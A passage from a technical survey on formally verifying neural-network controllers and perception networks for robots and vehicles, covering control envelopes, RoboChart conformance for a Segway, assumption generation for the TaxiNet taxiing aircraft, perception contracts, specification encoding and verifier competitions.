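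A violation of an envelope does not always lead to an accident. The envelope may forbid some harmless commands, or the robot may never reach the state where the violation occurs. The second possibility does not apply to cruise control, because the proof allows the car to start anywhere in the invariant.

### Comparison with closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues also tried four closed-loop reachability tools on the larger cruise-control network. The tools had to cover only 0.009% of the states that N³V covers. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control period. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned "unknown" in all 26 configurations tried. N³V took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe for unlimited time, except in the small region near contact.

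The times are not directly comparable because N³V started with an invariant and an envelope that people had already proved, whereas the other tools had to compute the car's motion. JuliaReach and CORA can also prove the ARCH-COMP cruise-control benchmark in a few seconds, so the times depend heavily on the network, plant and starting set. The experiment still shows how much computation an existing proof can save.

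The researchers then tried to make the same inductive argument with NNV, by proving that no step leaves the invariant. NNV cannot represent the invariant's curved edge, so they replaced it with straight lines that cut off some states. With one choice of lines, NNV "verified" the retrained network for gaps between 2 and 3, but it also "verified" the original network, which was known to be unsafe. The lines had removed the states near the edge of the invariant, where a wrong command is most dangerous.

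### Replacing a state machine in RoboChart

In *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock require a closer match between the network and the controller it replaces. They use RoboChart, a graphical language for modelling robot software as state machines that exchange events with each other and with the hardware. They extended it with a component that contains a trained ReLU network, including its weights. The network replaces a state machine, and the proof shows that it behaves the same way as the state machine, up to a small numerical error.

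Their example is a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to keep itself upright. Three controllers compute corrections for its tilt, speed and rotation, and the software combines these to set the speeds of the two motors. The network replaces the tilt controller, which calculates

u = P·e + D·d,

where e is the tilt angle, d is a gyroscope reading of how fast the angle is changing, and P and D are constants called gains. Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, gives the weights of the replacement. It has only two ReLUs and, with rounded weights, computes

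y = ReLU(0.745·ReLU(1.228e + 0.133d + 0.125) − 0.108).

When both ReLUs are active, the network's formula simplifies to about 0.915e + 0.099d − 0.014, so training produced almost the same kind of formula as the original. But the network's output is never negative, and a Segway must correct its balance in both directions, so the network can match the controller only after the physical values are scaled and shifted into a suitable range.

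The method applies to controllers that read all their inputs and then produce all their outputs in each cycle, and store nothing from one cycle to the next. The tilt controller meets these conditions. Many industrial controllers also add up past errors, so they would meet them only if another component kept the running total and supplied it as an input.

### Conformance within a tolerance

RoboChart has a precise mathematical meaning in terms of events. Model A refines model B if B can also produce every sequence of events that A can produce and refuse every event that A can refuse. A may therefore remove choices that B allows but may not add behaviour.

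A network almost never reproduces a formula exactly, so Attala and colleagues define a looser relation called conformance. A network conforms to the state machine within ε if changing each of its output values by less than ε could make it a refinement of that state machine. The inputs and the order of events must still match exactly. The researchers prove that if a design Q refines a specification P, and a network conforms to Q within ε, then the network also conforms to P within ε. A team can therefore refine an abstract design until it contains a suitable controller, then replace that controller with the network.

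Another of their theorems gives a sufficient condition for conformance that doesn't involve events. For the Segway, the network conforms if its output differs from P·e + D·d by less than ε for every pair of inputs. This condition concerns only the network, and they check it with Marabou.

### The tolerance that the queries establish

Attala and colleagues divide the range of each input into intervals, which gives a grid of square cells, and check each cell separately. Let w be the width of a cell and (e₀, d₀) its lower corner. Marabou searches the cell for an input whose output y satisfies

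y ≤ P·e₀ + D·d₀ − ε or y ≥ P(e₀ + w) + D(d₀ + w) + ε.

If P and D are positive, the two corners give the lowest and highest values that the original controller outputs anywhere in the cell. When Marabou finds nothing, the network's output is less than ε outside that range. But the range itself is (P + D)w wide. The network could be at the bottom of it, or slightly below, for an input at which the original controller is at the top. The queries therefore establish a tolerance of

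ε + (P + D)w,

and not ε, as the paper claims. If a gain can be negative, |P| + |D| is a safe substitute for P + D.

Attala's thesis states the queries differently, with the lower corner in both conditions. That version would establish the same overall tolerance, but a perfect copy of the controller would fail it whenever (P + D)w is at least ε. The proof in the thesis ends with the paper's conditions, so the difference is probably a misprint.

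The extra term matters if the cells are wide. Suppose, for illustration, that both inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with P = 0.9 and D = 0.1. A calculation from the published weights shows that the network's largest error would then be about 0.015. Queries with ε = 0.02 would succeed in every cell, and would establish the following:

| Cell width | Number of cells | Tolerance established |
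|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.021 |

A team that needs a tolerance of exactly 0.03 can choose cells of width 0.01 and set ε to 0.02. This controller does not need a grid, however, because its formula P·e + D·d is linear and Marabou accepts linear conditions that mix inputs and outputs. The team could establish the tolerance ε directly with two queries over the whole range, one to check whether y − P·e − D·d can be as high as ε and the other to check whether it can be as low as −ε. A grid is more useful when the original controller is nonlinear. The team can then find the original's lowest and highest outputs in each cell, and require the network's output to be less than ε above the lowest and less than ε below the highest. This also establishes the tolerance ε, provided the cells are small enough that the original's output varies by less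 than 2ε within each one.

The team can use any counterexample that Marabou finds to retrain the network. Attala compared Marabou with other verifiers and chose it partly because it was precise and scalable.

### From the tolerance to the robot

Proving conformance allows properties of the original software to carry over to the version with the network. Attala and colleagues proved in Isabelle that, with the conventional controller, both motor speeds equal P times the tilt angle if P is not zero, all the other gains are zero and the tilt is within a set limit. With a conforming network, the speeds are within the tolerance of this value.

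That property assumes D = 0, so it applies only to a network that imitates P·e. For a controller with both terms, the corresponding property requires the motor speeds to equal P·e + D·d. In the scaled example, a tilt of 0.5 and a gyroscope reading of 0.2 give 0.47. With a tolerance of 0.03, the network would set each speed between 0.44 and 0.50.

The tolerance passes unchanged to the motors because the software only adds the network's output to the other corrections. If the software multiplied the output by ten, the error in the motor speed would be ten times as large. If it compared the output with a threshold, a tiny error could make it take a different branch and change the order of events. Attala notes that conformance is not compositional in general. A team also can't keep the same tolerance by checking each new network only against the previous one, because the errors can add up. If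 a first network is within 0.03 of the controller and a second is within 0.03 of the first, the second may be 0.06 from the controller.

More importantly, the property concerns only the software, not the robot's motion. The model contains no equations for how a Segway tips over, so the proof does not show that it stays upright. In the notation W(S(N)), the proof covers S(N), the software and the network, but leaves out W, the physical world. Somebody still has to prove that the Segway can keep its balance when the motor speeds are off by up to the tolerance.

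Attala and colleagues say that ε should depend on the needs of the system. For the cart in the first section, the specification |f(x) + x| ≤ 1.5 requires the network's output f(x) to be within 1.5 m of −x, the ideal controller's output. That tolerance was calculated from the size of the safe zone and the strength of the gusts. The crosswind car's bound of 1.25 is also a tolerance around an ideal controller. A team using RoboChart could likewise derive ε from a proof about the plant, then check that the tolerance established by its queries is no larger than ε.

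Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024) presented the same method and Segway case study in a talk, *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers*. They listed more case studies, and models with timing and probability, as future work.

### Safe commands or a close copy

A control envelope gives the network the widest choice of commands in states where many commands are safe. In the cruise-control example, the network may choose any command at a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 10. Suppose a conventional controller brakes at 20 in that state. A network that had to match it to within 5 could brake only at between 15 and 25, although every other command would also be safe. It could learn to drive more smoothly or use less fuel than the original controller only within that range.

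A single tolerance can also be too loose in other states. At a closing speed of 31, the car has to brake at 93 or more, so a controller that brakes at 95 is safe, but a network within 5 of it could brake at only 90. Closer to the edge of the invariant, the only safe command is almost full braking, and no fixed tolerance is small enough. A team that chooses imitation therefore needs a conventional controller that keeps the car well away from the edge.

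An envelope preserves only the property it was proved to guarantee. A network that always brakes fully satisfies the cruise-control specification but makes the car unusable. A close copy of the original controller also keeps its other useful behaviour, such as following at a sensible distance, to the extent that this behaviour survives small errors. This is valuable when other software or a regulator already relies on how the original controller behaves.

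Imitation makes sense mainly when the original controller is too slow or too large to install. The lookup table for ACAS Xu, for example, takes up more than 2 GB. The Segway's tilt controller needs only two multiplications and an addition, so a network can hardly be smaller or faster. If the network is meant to outperform the conventional controller, an envelope is the better specification. The team can still train the network to copy the conventional controller first, then let it improve, and verify only that the final version stays inside the envelope.

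## Deriving a perception network's specification from the rest of the system

The obvious specification for a network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway by camera is "if the image shows the aircraft left of the centre line, report left". As with the red traffic light, nobody can write its condition as a formula over pixels. LaneNet, a widely used lane-detection network, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or 393,216 numbers. The formula would have to be true for every picture a camera could take from the left of the line, in any light or weather, and false for every other picture.

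As with the warehouse robot's 0.5 m error bound, the solution is to relate the estimate to the true state and leave out the image. For example, the specification might be "when the aircraft is left of the line, the estimate is never 'right'". The engineer treats the camera and the network as a single component whose input is the true state. The network never receives the true state, but the specification can still mention it. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) compare the true state to a ghost variable, which appears in a proof about a program but not in the program itself.

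Which errors the specification has to forbid depends on what the controller and the plant do with a wrong estimate.

### A vehicle with five positions

Suppose a vehicle on a taxiway has five possible lateral positions, from −2 on the left to 2 on the right, where −2 and 2 are off the taxiway. It starts at 0. At each step, the network reports "left", "centre" or "right". The controller then moves the vehicle one position away from the reported side, or leaves it in place for "centre".

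| True position | Report "left" | Report "centre" | Report "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | moves to 0 | stays at −1 | moves to −2, off the taxiway |
| 0 | moves to 1 | stays at 0 | moves to −1 |
| 1 | moves to 2, off the taxiway | stays at 1 | moves to 0 |

The specification has to forbid only two of the nine combinations of actual and reported position, whereas requiring perfect accuracy would forbid six. A network that always reports "centre" is wrong in two of the three positions, but it is safe here because the vehicle never moves sideways.

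This leniency depends on the model of the plant. Suppose a gust can also push the vehicle one position either way in each step. If the vehicle is at 1 and the network reports "centre", a gust can push it to 2. If it is at 0 and the network reports "left", the controller moves it to 1 and a gust can then push it to 2. Every wrong report is now dangerous, so the specification has to forbid all six, and the network that always reports "centre" no longer meets it.

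### Computing the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues automate this reasoning in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). They model the controller and the plant as labelled transition systems. Each system is a finite set of states connected by arrows labelled with actions. In the example, the actions are estimates, steering commands and updates of the true position. When these systems run in parallel, they perform shared actions simultaneously.

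Write M₁ for the controller and plant together, M₂ for the camera and network together, and Φ for the requirement. The researchers first check that M₁ meets Φ when every estimate is correct, which exposes any faults in the controller itself. The algorithm then computes an assumption A about M₂:

1. Combine M₁ with the negation of Φ, so that any run that violates the requirement enters an error state. Hide all actions that M₁ and M₂ do not exchange, such as steering commands.
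2. Propagate the error backwards. If a state can reach the error state through hidden actions and updates of the true position alone, mark it as an error too, because no estimate can prevent the violation from there.
3. Determinise the result. After hiding, M₁ may be in any of several states following the same visible sequence of actions. Merge these states into one, and treat the merged state as an error if any of its members is.
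4. Send every sequence that M₁ never produces to an extra state with no restrictions.
5. Remove the error state and all arrows into it. The remaining transition system is A.

For instance, when the vehicle is at position 1, the estimate "left" leads to a hidden command and then an update to position 2, which is an error. Step 2 moves the error back to the point just after the estimate. Step 5 then removes the arrow for that estimate, so A does not allow "left" at position 1.

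The assumption is used in a proof rule built from triples. The triple ⟨A, M, Φ⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies Φ. The rule is:

if ⟨A, M₁, Φ⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, Φ⟩,

where M₁ ‖ M₂ is the whole system and "true" means that nothing is assumed. This is the split proof from the first section, with A as ψ. The triple for M₁ is the system proof, and the algorithm guarantees it by construction. The triple for M₂ is the network proof, extended to include the camera.

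Păsăreanu and colleagues also prove that A is the weakest assumption, meaning that for every M₂, M₂ satisfies A if and only if M₁ ‖ M₂ satisfies Φ. A is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, so any camera and network that violate it can produce an unsafe run of the model. The proof for the crosswind car showed only that its ψ was sufficient.

A describes sequences of estimates, so it is awkward to test with single photographs. A second algorithm therefore extracts local specifications, which list the acceptable estimates for each true state. Together, the local specifications imply A, but they can be stricter than A. Suppose a network reports "centre" at 0 and "right" at −1. The vehicle starts at 0 and never reaches −1, so the network satisfies A even though it violates the local specification for −1.

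### The taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its perception network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers, five of them convolutional. It takes one camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, in metres, and its heading relative to the line, in degrees. An industry partner supplied the requirements that the aircraft stay within 8 m of the line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of it.

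The simplest model divides distance and heading into three intervals each. The middle intervals cover about 2.7 m and 11.7 degrees to either side of zero. The controller has three commands, "straight", "turn left" and "turn right", and issues each one for three of the nine possible estimates. The following table is worked out from the published assumption.

| True state | Commands that lead to an error | Forbidden estimates (of 9) |
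|---|---|---|
| Middle, pointing straight | none | 0 |
| Middle, pointing left | turn left | 3 |
| Middle, pointing right | turn right | 3 |
| Left side, pointing straight | turn left | 3 |
| Right side, pointing straight | turn right | 3 |
| Left side, pointing left | straight, turn left | 6 |
| Right side, pointing right | straight, turn right | 6 |

In this model, the aircraft cannot reach the other two states. The local specifications forbid 24 of the 63 combinations in the table, whereas requiring perfect accuracy would forbid 56.

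Using the same error bound in every state would be a poor specification for this controller, because whether an error is acceptable depends little on its size. Suppose the aircraft is 7.9 m right of the line and pointing 20 degrees to the right. An estimate of 2.6 m *left* of the line, with the correct heading, is allowed even though it is wrong by 10.5 m, because the controller still turns left. Now suppose the aircraft is 2.8 m right of the line and pointing 12 degrees to the right. An estimate of 2.6 m right of the line and 11 degrees to the right is forbidden, because both values fall into the middle intervals and the controller goes straight on.

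The computation remains manageable when distance is divided more finely and heading keeps its three intervals. With three distance intervals, the assumption over estimates alone has 7 states and M₁ has 99. With 101 distance intervals, the assumption has 301 states and M₁ has 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

The analysis assumes the worst case for perception, where any estimate can follow any image, but not for the plant, where each command has exactly one result because the model leaves out wind and slippery surfaces. A network that always reports "middle, pointing straight" therefore satisfies the assumption, as in the five-position example.

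Nobody has proved that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a proof infeasible because the network is complex and nobody can mathematically model the camera and the conditions around it. They propose using the local specifications to test and train networks, and the industry partner is using the specifications to help write requirements.

### Using the assumption as a monitor

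The assumption can also serve as a runtime monitor that stops the aircraft when the network produces a forbidden estimate. But checking the full assumption requires the true state, which the monitor does not have. The researchers therefore compute a second assumption that depends only on the estimates. It is at least as strict as the full assumption and can be much stricter.

In the five-position example without gusts, the monitor can calculate the position from past estimates because the vehicle starts at 0 and each move is predictable. It only has to check that the number of "left" reports never differs from the number of "right" reports by more than one. If the vehicle could start at −1, 0 or 1, the monitor would have to forbid "left" in case the vehicle was at 1 and "right" in case it was at −1, so it could allow only "centre".

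To find out how often the monitor would stop the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and added the resulting probabilities to the model. They confirmed with a model checker that the monitored aircraft never violates the two requirements. But for both versions of the network they tried, the probability that the monitor has intervened approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though much more slowly for the more accurate version.

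They also published one set of error probabilities for the three-interval model. With these probabilities, the monitor would intervene after about 15 steps on average. When the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight, the network's estimate makes the controller turn right 29% of the time. That turn puts the aircraft on the right side and pointing right, where only a left turn is safe, but 26% of the estimates there lead to a different command. The assumption is therefore false for this network, at least as modelled from the images. The monitor keeps the aircraft on the taxiway by repeatedly stopping it, which is acceptable only if stopping is safe and the operator can tolerate the delays. A later section uses such error rates to estimate the probability of an accident without a monitor.

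### Error bounds for continuous states

Most controllers respond continuously to distance and angle. The specification for perception is then usually an error bound that can vary with the true state. Researchers at the University of Illinois have developed this idea since 2021 and now call such a bound a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to satisfy two conditions:

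- **Conformance:** for every state in a stated region and every environmental condition in a stated range, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the closed loop meets the requirement even if each estimate can be any member of M(x).

The network proof establishes conformance, and the system proof establishes correctness. If both hold and the stated region contains every state the robot can reach, the robot meets its requirement.

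The contract depends heavily on the invariant used to prove correctness. Suppose a car is d metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step it moves towards the centre by half its estimated distance. If the estimate is d + e, the next distance is d − (d + e)/2 = (d − e)/2. The table gives the largest error allowed in either direction under three invariants.

| True distance | Car never moves farther from the centre | Same, but the car may move freely within 0.2 m | Car stays within 2 m |
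|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 0.4 m | 4 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 3.9 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | 3 m |
| 2 m | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |

Under the strictest invariant, the network has to be perfect at the centre of the lane, where an error does the least harm. Staying within 2 m is enough for this toy car. But a real car also has a heading, so the set of all positions on the road is not an invariant, as with the crosswind car, and the engineer needs a stronger condition.

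### Deriving the bound from the invariant

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) uses the strict kind of invariant for a simulated electric vehicle in a lane 4 m wide. LaneNet and some conventional code estimate the car's heading and its distance from the centre of the lane, and a standard steering controller acts on these estimates. The invariant requires that a combined measure of distance and heading error never increases from one step to the next.

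Their method divides the states into cells and derives a bound for each cell:

1. Run the network on images from the cell, at least 300 in this study, and fit a linear function from the true values to the estimates. This function gives the centre of the permitted set, so the contract allows for any systematic bias in the network.
2. Use an optimiser to find the estimate closest to this centre that would make the car violate the invariant from some state in the cell.
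3. Set the radius of the permitted set just below that distance.

The resulting contract is correct by construction. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, confirmed this for the C code of the controller and the vehicle model. In tests with the finest division, which had 160 cells, over 90% of LaneNet's estimates fell inside the permitted sets for several cells. This percentage rose when the cells were smaller and when the test images showed only one type of road.

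The scores were very low in a band of cells through the centre of the lane. The permitted radius there shrinks towards zero, as in the first column of the toy example, so LaneNet cannot meet it. Hsieh and colleagues argue that this matters little at the centre itself, since the car is where it should be. Their argument is reasonable, but the proof still does not cover those states. A robot that follows crop rows, with a different camera, network and vehicle model, gave nearly the same pattern.

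### Learning the contract from examples

Astorga and colleagues dealt with the band by relaxing the invariant so that the combined error may grow as long as it stays below a threshold ρ. They also replaced the spheres with more flexible shapes. In principle, the best contract is the largest set of pairs of true and estimated values that preserves the invariant, the counterpart of the weakest assumption. That set is often too complicated to write in a simple logic, so they look for a simpler contract that lies inside it and still includes all the safe estimates the network made on a set of training images.

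A learner and a checker take turns. The learner builds a decision tree that separates safe pairs from unsafe ones. The checker uses the optimiser Gurobi to search for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the pair becomes a new unsafe example and the learner builds a new tree.

One of the resulting contracts covers cars that are 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing towards it. When the combined error is small, the contract requires only that the network not overstate the car's angle towards the centre by more than 0.132 radians (7.6 degrees). It sets no limit on understating the angle, because that makes the car steer harder towards the centre. A person probably could not have guessed these numbers, but an engineer can read the contract and see why it is reasonable.

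For the lane-keeping car, the researchers used 24,144 images and divided the states into 40 regions. The most flexible kind of contract succeeded in all 40 with the relaxed invariant and a speed anywhere between 2.5 and 3 m/s. This took about five minutes per region where all the training images were safe, and about 15 minutes elsewhere. With the strict invariant and a fixed speed, it succeeded in 31 regions.

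They then tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. With the relaxed invariant, the flexible contracts correctly classified 99.9% of estimates as safe or unsafe in the regions where all the training images had been safe, and 89% in the other regions. The older spheres had included only about half of the safe training examples in those other regions on average, but they took seconds to compute, while the flexible contracts took minutes.

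In the system proof, the Gurobi solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns false counterexamples. The researchers check its counterexamples with a second solver, Z3, and accept the contract as safe if Z3 rejects them all. They acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

Checking position estimates against the contract can also catch errors that did no harm when they occurred. In one simulated image, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one. At low speed the car still satisfied the invariant, so a monitor that checked only the invariant would have missed the error. The estimate violates the contract because the contract must hold at every permitted speed, and at higher speeds the same estimate breaks the invariant. This kind of monitoring needs the car's true position, so it suits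 a test track with accurate position sensors better than an ordinary road.

### Restricting the environment

If the network is too inaccurate in some conditions, there may be no useful contract that covers every condition. Li and colleagues therefore adjust the range of conditions along with the contract. Their algorithm fits an error bound to sampled images and computes which states the robot can reach under that bound. If some of these states violate the requirement, it removes the conditions in which the network does worst, splits the starting states into smaller sets, and tries again. It returns either a contract and the conditions in which it is correct, or a set of starting states and conditions that appears to be unsafe.

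In one case study, an aircraft lands by camera from 2.3 km away, with varying daylight and sun angle. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had excluded most very dim and very bright conditions. It had also excluded some nearly normal daylight conditions in which the sun's glare hid the runway markings. Of 10 simulated landings under excluded conditions, 8 violated the requirement. None of the 30 landings under the remaining conditions did. In the other case study, a racing drone with 12 state variables failed in 19 of 20 flights under excluded conditions and in none of 20 under the remaining conditions.

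The algorithm does not aim for full conformance. The engineer chooses a target p, a margin ε and an acceptable probability δ of being wrong. The algorithm draws

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples and fits a bound that contains a fraction p + ε of them. For the aircraft, p was 90%, ε was 1% and δ was 0.1%, which requires about 34,500 samples. The researchers used 40,000, and the final bound contained 92.4% of the estimates. For the drone, the target was only 70%, and the bound contained 72.4%. The formula assumes a contract chosen before sampling, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the samples themselves, so a fresh test set would be better evidence.

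More seriously, the correctness proof assumes that *every* estimate is inside the bound. The 30 successful landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% were inside, so there were about 14 violations per landing on average. In one landing, the aircraft left the set of states that the analysis had computed as reachable, although it still met the requirement. The simulations suggest that the aircraft tolerates occasional large errors, which the proof does not explain.

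Later work has extended what contracts can prove but has not closed this gap. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) generalised contracts from safety to stability, so that a contract can show that an aircraft converges to its intended path. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still validates conformance empirically, citing the complexity of the perception system and of its dependence on the environment. The earlier *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) assumes that the system is smooth enough and shows that errors then stay bounded near the training data. An engineer still has to justify the smoothness assumption and show that the robot stays near the training data.

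### Proofs over modelled images

To prove conformance, a verifier needs a formula for the images, which can come from the geometry of the camera. In a simple camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the middle of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, a runway edge 10 m to the left and 200 m ahead appears 25 pixels left of the middle. If the aircraft drifts 2 m to the left, the edge moves to 20 pixels left of the middle. This formula makes the image a function of the aircraft's position, so "the aircraft is left of the centre line" becomes a simple condition on the function's inputs.

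*NNLander-VeriF* (2022), by Santa Cruz and Shoukry, applies this idea to a network that lands an aircraft using a camera. They join a geometric model of the camera to the network and turn the closed-loop requirement into several robustness queries, which existing verifiers can answer. Li and colleagues say the method gives strong guarantees, but that the camera model takes expertise to build and suits only one application. Păsăreanu and colleagues say the method does not scale to large networks.

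The other source is a learned image generator. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a network to produce runway images from the aircraft's state and a few latent variables, which are numbers that represent other variation between images. They connected the generator's output to the control network's input. The combined network has few inputs, so tools for state-based controllers can analyse it. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states.

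A team with a perception contract could use the same construction for its network proof. If G(s, z) is the image generated from state s and latent values z, the verifier would check that the network's estimate for G(s, z) is in M(s) for every s and z in the chosen ranges.

Both kinds of proof hold only for the modelled images. To apply the result to a real photograph taken in state s, the team would have to know that some permitted z produces that photograph or an image the network treats the same way. Nobody can prove this for every photograph the camera might take. A geometric model that draws only the runway's edges leaves out tyre marks and puddles, and a generator trained on clear days may never produce fog. Sydney Katz and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the images the generator approximates, and they propose a recall metric for comparing generators. A better recall score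 makes the proof more relevant to the real aircraft, but recall is measured on a finite set of images.

Counterexamples carry over to the real robot more easily than proofs, because a proof is useful only if the generator covers everything the camera might capture, while a counterexample needs only one realistic image. If the verifier finds a generated image for which the estimate breaks the contract, an engineer can look at the image, try to photograph the same scene, and add the photograph to the test set.

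## Encoding the specification, checking the network and joining the proofs

Perception contracts mostly rest on tests, but a verifier can check a controller network's specification for every input in its range. For the crosswind car, that specification is

whenever |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, |c + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25,

where x₀ and x₁ are the current and previous sensor readings in metres and c is the network's output. An engineer can't hand this straight to a tool, because the network does not receive metres.

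### The embedding gap

Networks learn best from inputs of similar size, so the software around them usually scales physical quantities first. The car's software maps readings from −4 to 4 m onto numbers from 0 to 1:

z = (x + 4)/8.

The network receives z₀ and z₁. Its output needs no scaling.

To translate ψ, the engineer replaces each reading x with 8z − 4. The range of ±3.25 m becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. The expression c + 2x₀ − x₁ becomes

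c + 2(8z₀ − 4) − (8z₁ − 4) = c + 16z₀ − 8z₁ − 4,

so the network has to satisfy

2.75 < c + 16z₀ − 8z₁ < 5.25.

An expert on cars could not tell at a glance whether these numbers are right. The table shows what can happen if the engineer skips some or all of the translation. Each network passes the query in its row. The car starts at the centre of the road, with no wind and a perfect sensor.

| Query given to the verifier | A network that passes | Car's position at step 5 |
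|---|---|---|
| ψ copied unchanged, with z in place of x | c = z₁ − 2z₀ | 3.6 m left of centre, off the road |
| Input range translated, output condition copied | c = −0.5 for every input | 5 m left of centre, off the road |
| Both translated | c = 4 − 16z₀ + 8z₁ | at the centre |

Without the full translation, the verifier still answers its query correctly, but the query does not express the intended specification. With no translation, the verifier checks inputs that correspond to readings from −30 to 22 m. A network that always gives the ideal output fails this query. At z₀ = z₁ = 0, for example, both readings are −4 m and the ideal output is 4, but the query requires an output between −1.25 and 1.25. With half the translation, the query is so weak that a network can pass even if its output does not depend on the sensor readings.

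In their 2025 paper, Daggitt and colleagues make the translation a separate step of the proof. Let e be the scaling of the inputs, u the conversion of the outputs back to physical units, and ξ the specification in the network's own numbers. The proof then needs three statements:

1. ξ(N)
2. for every g, ξ(g) implies ψ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
3. for every h, ψ(h) implies Φ(W(S(h)))

The expression u ∘ g ∘ e means "scale the inputs, apply g, then convert the outputs". The first statement suits a network verifier and the third suits an interactive theorem prover, but the second suits neither. Verifiers do not analyse conversion code, and a person working in a theorem prover would have to write out ξ by hand, which may involve tens of thousands of inputs. For the car, the second statement needs only the algebra above.

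Some translations are only approximate. Suppose the network receives a switch's setting as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". A query can list the two values as alternatives, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that each alternative drastically increases the computation needed for verification. Engineers therefore usually allow every value from 0 to 1. A proof over this range still covers both settings, but a counterexample may use a value such as 0.97, which the switch can't have.

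### What verifiers accept

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, an exchange format for trained networks, and the query from a file in VNN-LIB, a small language based on the input format of general logic solvers. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so the engineer has to negate the specification. The car needs two queries over the same input range:

c + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≥ 5.25

c + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≤ 2.75

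If neither has a solution, the network satisfies ξ. If the engineer forgets to negate, the tool searches for an input at which the network's output is acceptable and probably finds one immediately.

Most tools accept only linear constraints, with exceptions such as N³V. Many also require the output condition to involve only outputs, but the car's condition includes the inputs z₀ and z₁. For tools other than Marabou, an engineer can extend the network to output c + 16z₀ − 8z₁. Two extra nodes in each hidden layer carry z₀ and z₁ forward, and the ReLUs leave these values unchanged because neither is ever negative.

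Strict inequalities also cause trouble, because some solvers cannot express them exactly. The negation of "at most 5.25", for example, is "more than 5.25". An engineer can instead prove the slightly stronger condition "less than 5.25", if the network satisfies it, because a solver easily handles its negation, "at least 5.25".

Finally, the query can only state that some input exists, so it cannot alternate between "every" and "some", as in "for every reading there is a wind speed such that".

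Cordeiro and colleagues also criticised the VNN-LIB of the time because it could refer to only one network at a time and had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning. It lacked any way to abbreviate, so a robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics ran to a couple of thousand lines for a small image. ONNX was no more precise, since its documentation explained convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single vague sentence. Matthew Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, but he and his colleagues report in their 2026 study that solvers for nonlinear specifications do not yet support it.

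### How large a network can be

VNN-COMP is the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. αβ-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The benchmarks ranged from the small ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) schedules the next round for July 2026.

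According to Daggitt and colleagues, the best verifiers can prove some properties of networks with millions of neurons. Size is a poor guide to difficulty because the usual query for a large image network covers only a small region around one picture, whereas a controller's specification has to hold over its whole operating range. The controllers verified this way in earlier sections have at most a few hundred ReLUs, except for the oversized one in the crosswind car.

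Under the scoring rules, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A false "proved" can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds the violation, which limits how far a single tool can be trusted.

Foundation models that combine camera images with spoken or written instructions now control some robots, but no current verifier can analyse them. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid the problem by choosing a different interface, in which the large model passes its output to a small network that chooses the robot's action. The large model reads the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network has two layers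 of 32 units and also receives readings from safety sensors, such as an 11-ray laser scan in metres.

The specification requires that the small network never choose certain actions in certain sensor regions, whatever numbers the large model sends, so a hallucination in the large model cannot violate a proved property.

In four simulated set-ups, the verifier certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's input domain, taking from 23 seconds to 55 minutes. A runtime shield covers the rest and replaces unsafe actions. A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it.

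This result is weaker than the proofs for the crosswind car. The verifier relies on sampling, so it guarantees only with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. If the robot spends much of its time in that unsafe part, the rate of violations could be far higher than 0.5%. The specification also covers only single decisions, and Corsi and colleagues do not prove that obeying it keeps the robot out of collisions.

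### Using a counterexample

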